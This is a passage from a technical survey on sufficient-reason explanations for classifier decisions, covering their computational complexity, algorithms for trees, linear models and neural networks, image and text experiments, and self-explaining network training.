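Blanc and colleagues give a guarantee on length for any classifier with yes/no features, under the uniform distribution. Their approach starts from decision trees, where the path of an input is always a sufficient reason. One could approximate a complicated classifier by a tree and read out the path, but the tree might be far too large to build. A single path can still be short, so they compute only the path that x follows:

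1. For each feature, estimate how much fixing it would stabilize the classifier.
2. Add the feature with the largest effect to the set, and fix it at its value in x.
3. Repeat with the restricted classifier until the path reaches a preset length.
4. Estimate the probability that the set keeps the decision. Return the set if the probability is high enough, and otherwise report failure.

The method measures stability by taking a random input, redrawing each feature with a small probability p, and checking how often the class changes. It succeeds on the example where greedy Anchors fails. With p = 0.2, the class in that example changes 18 percent of the time. Fixing either of the two relevant features reduces this to 10 percent, while fixing an irrelevant one leaves it at 18 percent, so the method picks the two relevant features first.

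Let C be the size of the smallest robust reason, averaged over all inputs. Given a random input, the method returns, with probability at least 1 − γ, a set of features that keeps the decision with probability at least 1 − ε. The size of the set is at most polynomial in C, 1/ε and 1/γ, and does not depend on the total number of features. The running time is also polynomial.

This does not contradict the hardness results, because the method can fail on a fraction γ of inputs and its guarantee compares the size of its sets with an average over inputs. An input with a one-feature reason can still get a long one if most other inputs need many features. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) identifies two sources of error in the guarantee: the method can fail on some inputs, and the sets it returns allow exceptions.

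The polynomial bound is also very large. In the proof, the tree's depth is at most about C²/(εγ)⁹, and the path's length is at most about (depth/ε)³. For C = 2 and ε = γ = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the bound on the path's length exceeds 10⁵⁸ features. The theorem shows that the length need not grow with the number of features, but it gives no useful limit for a real classifier.

### Counting exceptions in decision trees

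For trees, the hard part is choosing which features to fix. *Approximating probabilistic explanations via supermodular minimization* (Bounia and Koriche, 2023) bases the choice on the number of exceptions, meaning inputs that agree with x on the fixed features but get a different class. It writes the error of a set S of fixed features as μ(S)/2^(n−|S|), where μ(S) is the number of exceptions and the denominator is the number of settings of the free features. Sets of the same size have the same denominator, so among them the set with the fewest exceptions has the lowest error.

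Fixing a feature never adds an exception, but it halves the number of settings, so the probability of error can rise. In the two-ones classifier, with the input (1, 1, 1), fixing 0, 1, 2 and 3 features leaves 3, 2, 1 and 0 exceptions.

The number of exceptions is also supermodular, which means that fixing a feature removes at least as many exceptions when a small set of features is already fixed as when a larger set containing it is. This holds because each exception disappears as soon as we fix any feature on which it differs from x, and it can disappear only once. In the three-test tree, with the input X = Y = Z = 1, there are four exceptions when nothing is fixed, and fixing Y removes three of them. If X is already fixed, only one exception is left, and fixing Y removes it. Bassan and colleagues prove that the probability for a single decision does not have this property in general.

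Supermodularity makes greedy methods a sensible choice. If we repeatedly fix the feature that removes the most exceptions, a standard result guarantees that the first k features chosen remove at least 63 percent as many exceptions as the best k would. On its own, this guarantee can be weak. Suppose a tree has 20 features, half of its roughly one million inputs are exceptions, and the best five features remove all of them. Under the guarantee, the greedy choice could still leave about 193,000 exceptions. But fixing any five features leaves only 32,768 inputs, so the guarantee rules out nothing. Stronger guarantees depend on how much the effects of the features overlap.

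Another shortcut is to accept a set from which no single feature can be removed. Such a set may still contain a smaller reason, as happens with deletion in the two-ones classifier, but this is rare for decision trees. Izza and colleagues cite experiments in which 99.8 percent of the approximate reasons were irreducible. According to Subercaseaux and colleagues, both this shortcut and Bounia and Koriche's method find small reasons for trees significantly faster than the exact SAT approach.

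*Using Submodular Optimization to Approximate Minimum-Size Abductive Path Explanations for Tree-Based Models* (Bounia, 2025) applies similar optimization to robust reasons, for settings where SAT solvers require too much computation. *Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models* (2025) extends these methods to models that output a number instead of a class. It replaces the precision of an explanation with a measure that is easier to optimize. For certain distributions, this gives approximation guarantees in polynomial time.

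In *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models*, Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider give fixed-parameter algorithms for decision trees and two kinds of rule-based classifier. These algorithms are fast when certain parameters of the problem are small. For trees, requiring only that the reason be small isn't enough, because finding a smallest reason is W[2]-hard in its size even at δ = 1.

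## Baseline reasons: cost and dependence on the baseline

Checking a baseline reason takes one run of the classifier on the mixed input, without ruling out counterexamples or counting settings. Finding a smallest reason takes polynomial time for trees and linear models. For networks it is NP-complete, which is probably still easier than the same task for robust or probabilistic reasons. However, a different baseline can give a completely different reason.

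| Classifier | Checking | Irreducible reason | Smallest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | one run | polynomial | polynomial |
| Linear model | one run | polynomial | polynomial |
| ReLU network | one run | not polynomial unless P = NP | NP-complete |

### Trees and linear models

The algorithm for trees comes straight from the definition rather than from a paper. Take each leaf with the same class as x, and compare the value that its path requires of each feature with the values in x and in the baseline z:

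- If both x and z have the required value, it doesn't matter whether we fix the feature.
- If only x has it, we must fix the feature.
- If only z has it, we must leave the feature free.
- If neither has it, no mixed input reaches this leaf, so we skip the leaf.

The features we must fix form the smallest set that leads to that leaf. Every baseline reason leads to some leaf of the right class and must contain that leaf's set, so the smallest of these sets is a smallest baseline reason.

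In the three-test tree, take the input X = Y = Z = 1 and the baseline X = Y = Z = 0. Reaching the leaf for Z = 1 and X = 1 requires fixing both features. Reaching the leaf for Z = 0 and Y = 1 requires fixing Y and leaving Z at its baseline value, so the smallest reason is {Y}.

This is a strange explanation, because the tree never tests Y when it classifies x. The baseline changes Z to 0, which sends the mixed input into the other half of the tree, where Y = 1 gives a yes. If we also fix Z, the mixed input goes back to the first half, where X is now 0 and the decision changes to no.

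For a linear model, fixing feature i changes the total by wᵢ(xᵢ − zᵢ), whichever other features are fixed. To explain a yes, we start from the baseline's total and fix the features with the largest gains first, until the total reaches the threshold. No other k features can raise the total more than the first k in this order, so the result is a smallest reason. Carter, Mueller and colleagues state this rule for linear scores in *What made you do this?* (2018), with the average input as the baseline.

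Gains can be negative. In the four-weight model, with the input (1, 0, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 1, 0, 0), the baseline's total is 3 and the gains are 5, −3, 2 and 2. Fixing feature 1 raises the total to 8, which is above the threshold of 6, but fixing feature 2 as well lowers it to 5. So even a linear model can have baseline reasons that stop being sufficient when we add a feature.

### Networks: choosing a set is choosing an assignment

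Bassan and colleagues prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that, for networks, deciding whether there is a baseline reason with at most k features is NP-complete. It is in NP because one can guess a set and run the network once. The hardness proof translates SAT into this problem. Given a formula φ with n variables:

1. Evaluate φ with every variable set to 1. If it is true, φ is satisfiable and there is nothing left to do.
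2. Otherwise, build the formula "φ or (x₁ and x₂ and … and xₙ)" and translate it into a ReLU network.
3. Explain the all-ones input, which gets a yes because of the second part, and use the all-zeros baseline.
4. Ask whether there is a reason with at most n − 1 features.

The mixed input is 1 on the fixed features and 0 on the free ones, so each set of fixed features corresponds to an assignment for φ. If the set has at most n − 1 features, at least one variable is 0, so the second part of the formula is false and the network returns yes only if the assignment makes φ true. A reason with at most n − 1 features therefore exists exactly when φ is satisfiable.

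For example, let φ be (a or b) and (not a or not b), which is false when both variables are 1. Fixing only a gives a = 1 and b = 0, which makes φ true, so {a} is a reason. If we add the clauses "a or not b" and "not a or b", φ becomes unsatisfiable and the only reason left is {a,b}.

The proof also works for networks that accept real numbers, because every mixed input here consists only of zeros and ones. The corresponding proof for robust reasons needed extra units to handle values between zero and one.

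Irreducible reasons are hard to find too. In this construction, the set of all n features is irreducible exactly when φ is unsatisfiable, so a fast method for finding any irreducible reason would also solve SAT. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) use a nearly identical formula in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* to prove that deciding whether a given set is an irreducible baseline reason is coNP-complete. Checking whether a set is a baseline reason is fast, but deleting features one at a time can stop before reaching an irreducible reason because the form is not monotone.

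### A gap in the proof about nearly smallest reasons

Bassan and colleagues also claim that it is NP-hard to find a baseline reason within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for every ε > 0. (Their appendix restates the theorem with the weaker factor n^(1/2−ε), but the lemma used to prove it has the stronger one.) The claim is true, but their proof does not establish it.

The proof starts from the problem of finding a largest clique in a graph, which is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1−ε). Each vertex becomes a feature, and the network returns yes if all vertices with the value 1 are adjacent to each other. The input is all zeros and the baseline is all ones, so the features outside the reason become 1, and the decision stays the same exactly when their vertices form a clique. A smallest reason is therefore the complement of a largest clique. The proof ends there, without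 comparing the approximation factors.

Those factors do not carry over. If a graph has 10,000 vertices and its largest clique has 100, the smallest reason has 9,900 features. Returning all 10,000 features is then within about 1 percent of the minimum, although it corresponds to an empty clique. The smallest reason in this construction is always easy to approximate within a factor of 2. A reason must contain at least one vertex of every non-adjacent pair, so we can start with an empty set and keep adding both vertices of a non-adjacent pair that has neither in the set, until no such pair is left. These pairs do not overlap and every reason contains at least one vertex from each, so our set is at most twice the minimum size.

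Padding the SAT proof with extra features fills the gap. Let φ have m variables and be false when they are all 1. Add features that φ ignores until there are n = m^(1/ε), rounded up, and let the network compute "φ is true or all n features are 1". As before, the input is all ones and the baseline is all zeros.

If φ is satisfiable, the variables that a satisfying assignment sets to 1 form a sufficient reason, and there are at most m − 1 of them. If φ is unsatisfiable, only the full set of n features is sufficient. A method guaranteed to find a reason within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest would return fewer than n features in the first case, because (m − 1) × n^(1−ε) is less than n, and exactly n in the second, so it would solve SAT. With 20 variables and ε = 1/3, there are 8,000 features, and the smallest reason has either at most 19 features or all 8,000.

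### Sufficient Input Subsets

Carter and colleagues' method, Sufficient Input Subsets, looks for small baseline reasons in any model that outputs a score. It requires the score to stay at or above a threshold τ, which can be stricter than keeping the same class. In their tests on handwritten digits, τ was a probability of 0.7. The baseline gives every feature its average value in the data, and "masking" a feature means replacing it with that value. The search goes backwards and then forwards:

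1. Start with all the features. Mask the one whose loss leaves the score highest, and repeat until every feature is masked.
2. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches τ. The restored features are the first reason.
3. Mask that reason for good and repeat the search on the other features. Stop when the features that remain no longer reach τ together.

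Unlike deletion, the first step (the backward pass) continues after the score falls below τ, because the score may rise again. On the two-ones classifier with baseline 000, deletion gets stuck, but the backward pass continues and reaches a point where the original decision returns.

Carter and colleagues prove that no single feature can be removed from any reason their method returns, but removing several at once may still leave a sufficient reason. Suppose a classifier returns yes if all three features are 1 or if only the third is 1, and the input is all ones with baseline 000. Masking any one feature changes the answer to no, so the method has no basis for choosing and may mask the third feature first. It then never tests {3}, which is sufficient, and returns all three features. Because the method runs in polynomial time, it must fail to return an irreducible reason for some networks unless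 P = NP.

Finding one reason takes about p²/2 runs of the model for p features. That is roughly 308,000 runs for an MNIST image with 784 pixels and about 1.3 billion for a photo of 224 by 224 pixels. A graphics processor can do many of these runs at once.

The reasons can show differences between models that accuracy does not. Carter and colleagues trained two networks of different designs to recognize handwritten digits, with similar accuracy. When they gave the sufficient pixels for one network to the other, the second network usually did not reach the same decision. One network relied mainly on short connected strokes in a small part of the digit, and the other on pixels spread across the whole digit.

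### Covering parts of an image

For images, the natural way to use a baseline is to cover up part of the picture. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that gives the original class when all the others have the background color. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* develops their method into a tool called ReX:

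1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles and run the network on every combination of covered and uncovered rectangles.
2. Score each rectangle by how few rectangles are enough for the original class when it is one of them. A rectangle that is enough by itself scores 1, and two that are only enough together score 1/2 each.
3. Divide the rectangles in a sufficient combination into four again, and continue until the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels or all four score the same.
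4. Repeat with other random divisions, 20 by default, and average the scores to rank the pixels.
5. Cover the whole image and uncover pixels in order of rank until the network returns the original class.

The number of runs grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels. Explaining an image took about 6 seconds on average. On photos from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, the sets contained 3.3 percent of the pixels for ResNet50, a common network, 2.9 percent for ConvNext, another common network, and 16.9 percent for ViT, a network of a different design. The sets were larger when Chockler and colleagues applied the last step to rankings from other methods. For example, LIME's ranking gave 6.5 percent for ResNet50.

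ReX assumes that important pixels lie in important rectangles. This could fail for isolated pixels. The final set may also contain pixels it does not need, because a pixel added early may become unnecessary once later ones are in the set. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (2019) points this out about the same last step.

A very small set can also preserve the class but little of the confidence. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a photo that ResNet50 classifies as a washbasin with confidence 0.6. The sufficient pixels give the same class with confidence 0.04, which can still be the highest score among 1,000 classes. A larger set of pixels raises the confidence to about 0.76, above that of the whole photo. Matching the original 0.6 takes 82 percent of the image, because the added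 pixels lower the confidence again.

In another example, a few pixels are enough for ResNet50 to recognize a ladybug. Uncovering 10 or 20 more (the paper gives both numbers) changes the class to a young newt, although ResNet50 classifies the whole photo as a ladybug. Someone who sees only the sufficient pixels would not expect uncovering more of the same ladybug to change the class.

### How much the baseline matters

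The baseline can determine the reason entirely. Suppose a classifier returns yes only if all n features are 1, and the input is all ones. A reason must include every feature that is 0 in the baseline, and it needs no others. For any set of features, from the empty set to all n, we can therefore choose a baseline that makes it the only irreducible reason. By contrast, the only robust reason over all inputs is the full set.

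Experiments on real models have measured how much different baselines change the model's output, which is only indirect evidence about the reasons. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of coloring covered image segments: six single colors, a random color for each segment, and each segment's own average color. The average color hid less from the classifier than any single color did, and the difference grew when the segments were smaller, because small segments are nearly uniform. With one pixel per segment, the "covered" image is the original image, so the empty set is a reason. Average colors should therefore tend to give smaller reasons, but only because they leave more of the image visible.

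Carter and colleagues replace a feature with its average over the whole dataset, rather than with the color of a segment in one image. They found that using this average changed predictions about as much as using random values drawn from the data. Replacing features with zeros changed predictions more, so they considered zero a worse way to represent missing information.

Chockler and colleagues defend using a single baseline for images. They argue that explanations are much less intuitive when the chosen pixels must be sufficient whatever the other pixels contain, and cite the results of Anchors on images. Kelly and Chockler propose a compromise in which the chosen pixels must be sufficient with each of several baselines, which may include other photos. This guarantee is stronger than a single baseline gives, but it is robust only if the baselines cover every possible setting of the other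 pixels.

Using many baselines also makes the search harder, even for simple models. Suppose a classifier returns yes if at most one of its n features is 0, and the input is all ones. Given a graph with n vertices, we can create one baseline for each edge, with 0 at the edge's two ends and 1 everywhere else. A set works for all the baselines exactly when it contains at least one end of every edge, so a smallest such set is a smallest vertex cover, which is NP-hard to find. A linear model with equal weights can compute this classifier, and so can a tree with about n²/2 leaves. For a tree and a fixed number of baselines, the search still takes polynomial time, because one can try every combination of one leaf per baseline. A tree with 100 leaves of the right class has up to 10,000 combinations for two baselines and 10 billion for five.

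## Implausible inputs, and networks trained to give their own reasons

All three forms of sufficient reason depend on what the classifier does with mixed inputs, and many mixed inputs could never occur. A table row might list someone as both a husband and never married, and an image might show part of a digit surrounded by noise. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, because they are unlike anything in the training data. Ignoring them can make reasons shorter but also much harder to compute. Another remedy is to train the network on mixed inputs and have it output its own reasons. Producing a reason then takes almost no time per decision, but the reason isn't guaranteed to be sufficient.

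### A reason that depends on the random seed

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the simple case of the language model BERT trained to label single words as positive or negative, with the MASK token as the baseline for explaining its decisions. Apart from the word itself, the only mixed input is a MASK token on its own. The training data contained no such input, so its label depends largely on accidents such as the random initialization.

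Suppose the classifier labels the MASK token "positive". The empty set is then a baseline reason for every positive label, as if the word had no effect on it. For every negative label, the only baseline reason is the word itself. Retraining with a different random seed might change the label of MASK to "negative" and swap the two cases, even if every real word kept its label.

These reasons are correct, since the network does give MASK that label. Hase and colleagues object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data, while these reasons reflect the random seed.

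They also measured how networks react to missing words. They trained ten copies of BERT and ten of a similar model, RoBERTa, on each of two tasks: judging film reviews (SST-2) and deciding how two sentences relate logically (SNLI). They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words at random and compared five ways of doing so. They removed the same words each time, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. For BERT on film reviews, replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing them with MASK. Averaging the prediction over likely substitute words was often more than 10 points less accurate than the best method, although it seems the most natural method.

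To address this, Hase and colleagues add a copy of each training example with 50 to 95 percent of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. This raised accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by 0.7 points on average.

Small sufficient sets also became harder to find for SNLI. For the ordinary networks, the best search found small sets of words that raised confidence in the original prediction by 1.7 points on average, while for the retrained networks the best sets lowered it by 14 points. Some of the apparent sufficiency in the ordinary networks therefore probably came from erratic behavior on incomplete sentences. These scores changed much less on the other datasets.

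Implausible inputs still matter if someone might submit them deliberately. But an explanation for an ordinary loan applicant doesn't need to cover contradictory inputs, such as one that lists a person as both a husband and never married.

### Ruling out impossible inputs

*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) assumes a known constraint that every real input meets. A set S is then sufficient if every input that meets the constraint and agrees with x on S gets the same class as x. For example, if doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the reason "A prescribed and B not prescribed" shortens to "A prescribed".

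In the four-weight model, suppose features 2, 3 and 4 always have the same value. If we fix feature 2 at 1, features 3 and 4 must also be 1, and the three together contribute 7, above the threshold of 6. Each of {2}, {3} and {4} is therefore a sufficient reason for the all-ones input, whereas the smallest reasons without the constraint have two features. Feature 1, which has the largest weight, no longer belongs to any irreducible reason.

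A constraint can only remove counterexamples, so every robust reason remains sufficient, but many of its features may become unnecessary. For example, if x₁ = 1 implies that all the other features are 1, a reason that fixes all n features at 1 shrinks to x₁ alone.

Gorji and Rubin show that existing methods can find these reasons without modification. To explain a yes, we apply these methods to a new classifier that returns yes if the input breaks the constraint or the original classifier returns yes. If the new classifier instead returned no for impossible inputs, a reason would also have to guarantee that the input is possible, which can make it longer.

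In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) used a program to extract if-then rules that have no exceptions in the training set, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married", and treated them as constraints. They explained decision lists (ordered if-then rules), boosted trees and networks with binary weights. The table gives the average size of the smallest reasons in some of their tests.

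| Dataset and model | Sufficient, no rules | Sufficient, with rules | Contrastive, no rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Income, boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Income, network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Reoffending, decision list | 9.51 | 5.58 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Lending, boosted trees | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |

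Sufficient reasons get shorter, but contrastive reasons get longer because the changed input must satisfy the rules. In one example, a model predicts a low income for a separated man who doesn't live with family. Changing his marital status to "married" would change the prediction, but under the rules, men in his living situation are separated, so his living situation has to change too.

The rules also affect how reliable sampling methods appear. Only 7 to 24 percent of the sets that Anchors found were robust reasons without the rules, depending on the type of model, compared with 70 to 74 percent when the rules were applied. Many of the counterexamples were therefore inputs that the rules exclude.

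The guarantee depends on how accurate the rules are. The program found about 2,100 rules per dataset, and on average a rule held for about 99 percent of records outside the training set. If a dataset had 2,000 rules with that accuracy, a new record would break 20 of them on average. This puts a reason at risk only if the reason relies on one of the broken rules, so Yu and colleagues also report which rules each reason uses.

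Readers also need to know the rules to interpret a sufficient reason. Suppose a classifier returns yes when at least two of a, b and c are 1, and the input is a = b = 1 and c = 0. Under a rule that a and b are always 1 when c is 0, {c} is a sufficient reason for the yes, although c = 0 counts against it. This reason is correct, but it would mislead almost anyone who didn't know the rule.

### The cost of staying in distribution

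Nobody can write down rules that separate plausible images from implausible ones, so the usual substitute is a detector, a second model trained to recognize plausible inputs. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) proves that, for a broad range of questions and models, explaining a classifier together with a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector alone. This is a serious problem because recognizing plausible images can require a much more complex model than classifying them.

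A small construction shows why this is true for sufficient reasons. Take any network g and an input x for which g returns yes. Let the classifier be a tree that returns yes only for x, and let the detector accept x and every input for which g returns no. Any counterexample must be an accepted input other than x, so g must return no for it. A set is therefore sufficient for the tree among plausible inputs exactly when it is sufficient for g among all inputs. This makes explaining the trivial tree as hard as explaining the network. The same argument works with a linear model in place of the tree.

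| Task | Tree | Tree with network detector | Linear model | Linear model with network detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest contrastive reason | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Counting settings | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Tree classifiers are easier to explain when the detector is simpler. If the detector is also a tree, we can attach a copy of the classifier to each leaf where the detector accepts, remove repeated tests, and explain the combined tree. With 50 leaves in the detector and 100 in the classifier, the combined tree has at most 5,000 leaves. Linear models can't be combined this way. Finding a smallest contrastive reason for a linear classifier is NP-complete even if the detector is also linear, because the same difficulty arises as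 when two linear models vote.

These are worst-case results. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the rules reduced the average time to compute a sufficient reason from 196 to 152 milliseconds for networks and barely changed it for boosted trees.

### Training a network to output its reasons

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues propose sufficient subset training (SST), which makes the explanation part of the network's output. Besides its prediction, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features that get at least 0.5 form the set S. Both outputs use the same hidden layers. Each training step works as follows:

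1. Run the network on x to get a predicted class and a set S.
2. Build a mixed input that keeps the features in S and replaces the others.
3. Run the network on the mixed input.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce L_pred + λL_faith + ξL_card.

The prediction loss, L_pred, is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class of x. The faithfulness loss, L_faith, uses the same formula for the mixed input, but with the class the network predicted for x in place of the correct class. The loss is 0.01 if that class gets probability 0.99 on the mixed input, and 0.69 if it gets 0.5. The cardinality loss, L_card, is the sum of the numbers in the second output, so minimizing it encourages small sets. Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 and tuned ξ.

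The replacement values in step 2 depend on the form of reason:

- For baseline reasons, the free features take their baseline values.
- For probabilistic reasons, they take random values from the chosen distribution.
- For robust reasons, an attack chooses them. It starts at a random point in a ball of radius 0.12 and takes 10 steps. Each step moves every free feature by 0.01 in the direction that seems most likely to change the decision, without leaving the ball.

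### Results on images

Bassan and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet, using the attack to choose the values of the free pixels. They compared these networks' sets with those that Anchors, Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS) and a gradient-based search found for ordinary networks. In the table, "Faithful" is the share of test images for which the decision stayed the same when the pixels outside the set were attacked.

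| Method | MNIST size | MNIST faithful | CIFAR-10 size | CIFAR-10 faithful | ImageNet size | ImageNet faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 20.88% | 86.47% | 20.29% | 88.94% |
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 0.87% | 84.64% | 0.15% | 77.32% |
| Gradient search | 40.36% | 97.56% | 60.7% | 92.41% | 78.97% | 90.92% |
| SST | 1.42% | 99.28% | 12.99% | 90.43% | 0.46% | 80.88% |

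On MNIST, SST had the smallest and most faithful sets, with about 11 pixels each. On ImageNet, its sets failed for almost one image in five. Anchors' sets were more faithful there but 44 times as large as SST's. SIS found smaller sets than SST, but they failed more often.

The gain in speed is much clearer. An SST network outputs its reason for an ImageNet photo in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while Anchors took 119 seconds on average and SIS took 262. SST training lowered accuracy on the larger tasks, by 1.96 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet, but raised it by 0.15 points on MNIST.

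On MNIST, Bassan and colleagues also trained networks for the other two forms. When the free pixels took uniformly random values, the sets contained 0.65 percent of the pixels and kept the decision for 99.11 percent of the images. When the baseline was black, the sets contained 23.69 percent of the pixels and kept the decision for 96.52 percent of the images, and accuracy fell by 1.26 points. Bassan and colleagues suggest that a fixed baseline pushes the network further from realistic images than random values or small attacks do. This seems doubtful, since an MNIST image with some pixels blacked out looks far more like a digit than one covered in random noise.

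### Results on text

For text, Bassan and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB film reviews and on SNLI. The baseline form used the MASK token, and the probabilistic form used random words.

| Method | IMDB size | IMDB baseline | IMDB random | SNLI size | SNLI baseline | SNLI random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.12% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 10% | 40.24% | 35.24% |
| SIS | 22.57% | 97.89% | 88.97% | 12.74% | 49.29% | 44.84% |
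| SST, baseline | 28.96% | 98.05% | – | 39% | 95.88% | – |
| SST, probabilistic | 49.7% | – | 95.67% | 53.69% | – | 95.35% |

On SNLI, SST is far more faithful than the other methods, but its sets are three to five times as large. SNLI has three classes, so the figures for Anchors are close to chance. On IMDB, SIS does almost as well as SST in the baseline test, with smaller sets. SST lowered accuracy by less than one point on both tasks and took about a millisecond per text, compared with 15 to 95 seconds for the methods in the table.

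The probabilistic sets contain about half the words. Bassan and colleagues think they are larger than the baseline sets because random words are more disruptive than MASK tokens. Another cause may be that the second output hardly changed from its random starting point. This kept the sets at 50 percent of the pixels in their MNIST tests with a black baseline when ξ was close to zero. If something similar happened here, part of the selection is arbitrary.

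### Faithful under attack, but not proved

The 99.28 percent on MNIST is the share of images for which this attack failed, and a failed attack does not prove that a set is robustly sufficient. The attack is also weak, because 10 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.10, while its allowed range is 0.24 wide. A pixel that starts at the bottom of its range can't get back to its original value.

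A high score also doesn't show that the chosen pixels matter. When almost all the pixels are free, training against the attack is nearly the same as adversarial training, a standard way to make networks resist small changes. If no change in the ball alters a network's decisions, the empty set is a robust reason for all of them. Attacking the same network with no pixels fixed, or with 11 random ones fixed, would test whether the chosen pixels matter, but the main comparison includes neither test.

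Training the two outputs together also risks creating a code between them. The second output depends on the whole image, so it could select a pixel in one place for every 3 and in another place for every 5. The first output could learn to recognize the digit from that pixel's position in a mixed input, while still using the digit's shape in complete images. The pixel would then be sufficient, but it would not show how the network classifies real images. Hase and colleagues avoid this by removing words at random. I know of no direct evidence that SST networks use such a code, but it is suspicious that about five pixels surrounded by random noise were enough to preserve the decision on MNIST.

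The comparison with other methods also uses different networks. Anchors and SIS explain an existing ordinary network, while SST explains only the network it trains. A bank that wants reasons for its current model's decisions would have to replace the model to use SST. Training with SST takes at least twice as much computation as ordinary training, and more with attacks.

SST doesn't contradict the hardness results, because it returns one set per input without guaranteeing that the set is sufficient, irreducible or close to the smallest possible. Users can check afterwards, with little computation, whether a set is sufficient in the baseline or probabilistic sense. Robust sufficiency is harder to check for ResNet50, which is far larger than the networks for which verifiers have found robust reasons.

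### Later work

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) applies self-explaining networks to predictions about business processes that are still running. It uses the probabilistic form, so a reason must preserve the prediction with high probability.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) instead uses networks whose reasons are easier to prove. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds their outputs. Each feature's worst case therefore doesn't depend on the other features, so one can sort the features by how much fixing them helps, as for a linear model. According to Refaeli and colleagues, the number of verifier queries needed to find a smallest robust reason grows only linearly with the number of features.

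However, additive models are so restricted that they can't compute even the three-test tree, because the effect of X in that tree depends on Z. Refaeli and colleagues therefore extend the approach to additive models that include interactions between features.

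## Features that suffice for every input

All the reasons so far explain a single decision. A bank might also want to know which features its model uses at all. A global sufficient reason is one set of features that is a sufficient reason for every input. Bassan and colleagues define it in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* by the condition

f(x_S; z_S̄) = f(x) for every x and every z.

A set of features S suffices for every input if any two inputs that agree on S get the same class. Exactly one such set is irreducible, meaning that no feature can be removed without losing sufficiency, and it often contains nearly every feature. A weaker form, which averages over inputs, allows smaller sets.

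### The only irreducible set

A single decision can have many irreducible reasons, such as the 352,716 sets of 11 features in the 21-feature classifier. But a classifier has only one irreducible global reason, which consists of every feature that can change the class of at least one input when no other feature changes.

Every global reason must contain these features, because leaving one of them free would allow the class to change. Together they are also sufficient. If two inputs agree on all of them, we can turn one into the other by changing the remaining features one at a time. No step changes the class, so both inputs have the same class.

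The argument assumes that every combination of values is a possible input. If two features always had the same value and the classifier returned that value, either feature alone would be enough, so there would be two irreducible sets.

Bassan and colleagues also show that each feature in the set belongs to every sufficient reason for at least one input, and that any feature outside it is redundant, so it never appears in an irreducible reason for any input. Deletion therefore returns the same set whatever order the features are tried in, and this set is the smallest that suffices for every input.

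The global reason tends to be large because it includes every feature that can change the decision on even one input. In the four-weight model, two features are enough to explain the all-ones input, but the global reason contains all four. Feature 4, for example, changes the decision for (1, 0, 0, 0) by raising the total from 5 to 7. *Unifying Formal Explanations* criticizes the strict form because of this tendency. A network's global reason can leave out a pixel only if changing that pixel cannot change the class of any possible image, including images of pure noise. Trees are an exception, since a tree with 100 leaves has 99 tests and so uses at most 99 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image.

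### Easier for trees and networks, harder for linear models

| Classifier | Checking, one input | Checking, all inputs | Smallest, one input | Smallest, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Linear model | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

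For trees and networks, finding a smallest reason for one input is hard partly because there are so many candidates. But only one irreducible set of features suffices for every input, so we can decide about each feature separately.

For a tree, we can do this by comparing every pair of leaves with different classes. If their paths require opposite values for exactly one feature, that feature belongs to the set, because changing it can move an input from one leaf to the other. In the three-test tree, the yes leaf (Z = 1, X = 1) and the no leaf (Z = 0, Y = 0) conflict only on Z, so Z belongs to the set. A tree with 100 leaves has at most 2,500 pairs to compare. The method also leaves out features that a tree tests but that never affect its output, such as x₁ in the tree that returns x₂ on both branches.

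For a network, a verifier can check whether changing a feature ever changes the class. With n features, n such checks find the set that suffices for every input. Each check is coNP-hard in the worst case. A perfect verifier would make finding this set feasible, but finding a smallest reason for one input would probably still be infeasible. In practice, the checks are likely to be slow because they cover all inputs instead of a small ball around one image.

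For linear models, by contrast, a global reason is harder to check than a reason for one input. Checking one input requires computing only a single worst case. A global reason must work for every setting of the fixed features, and there are exponentially many settings.

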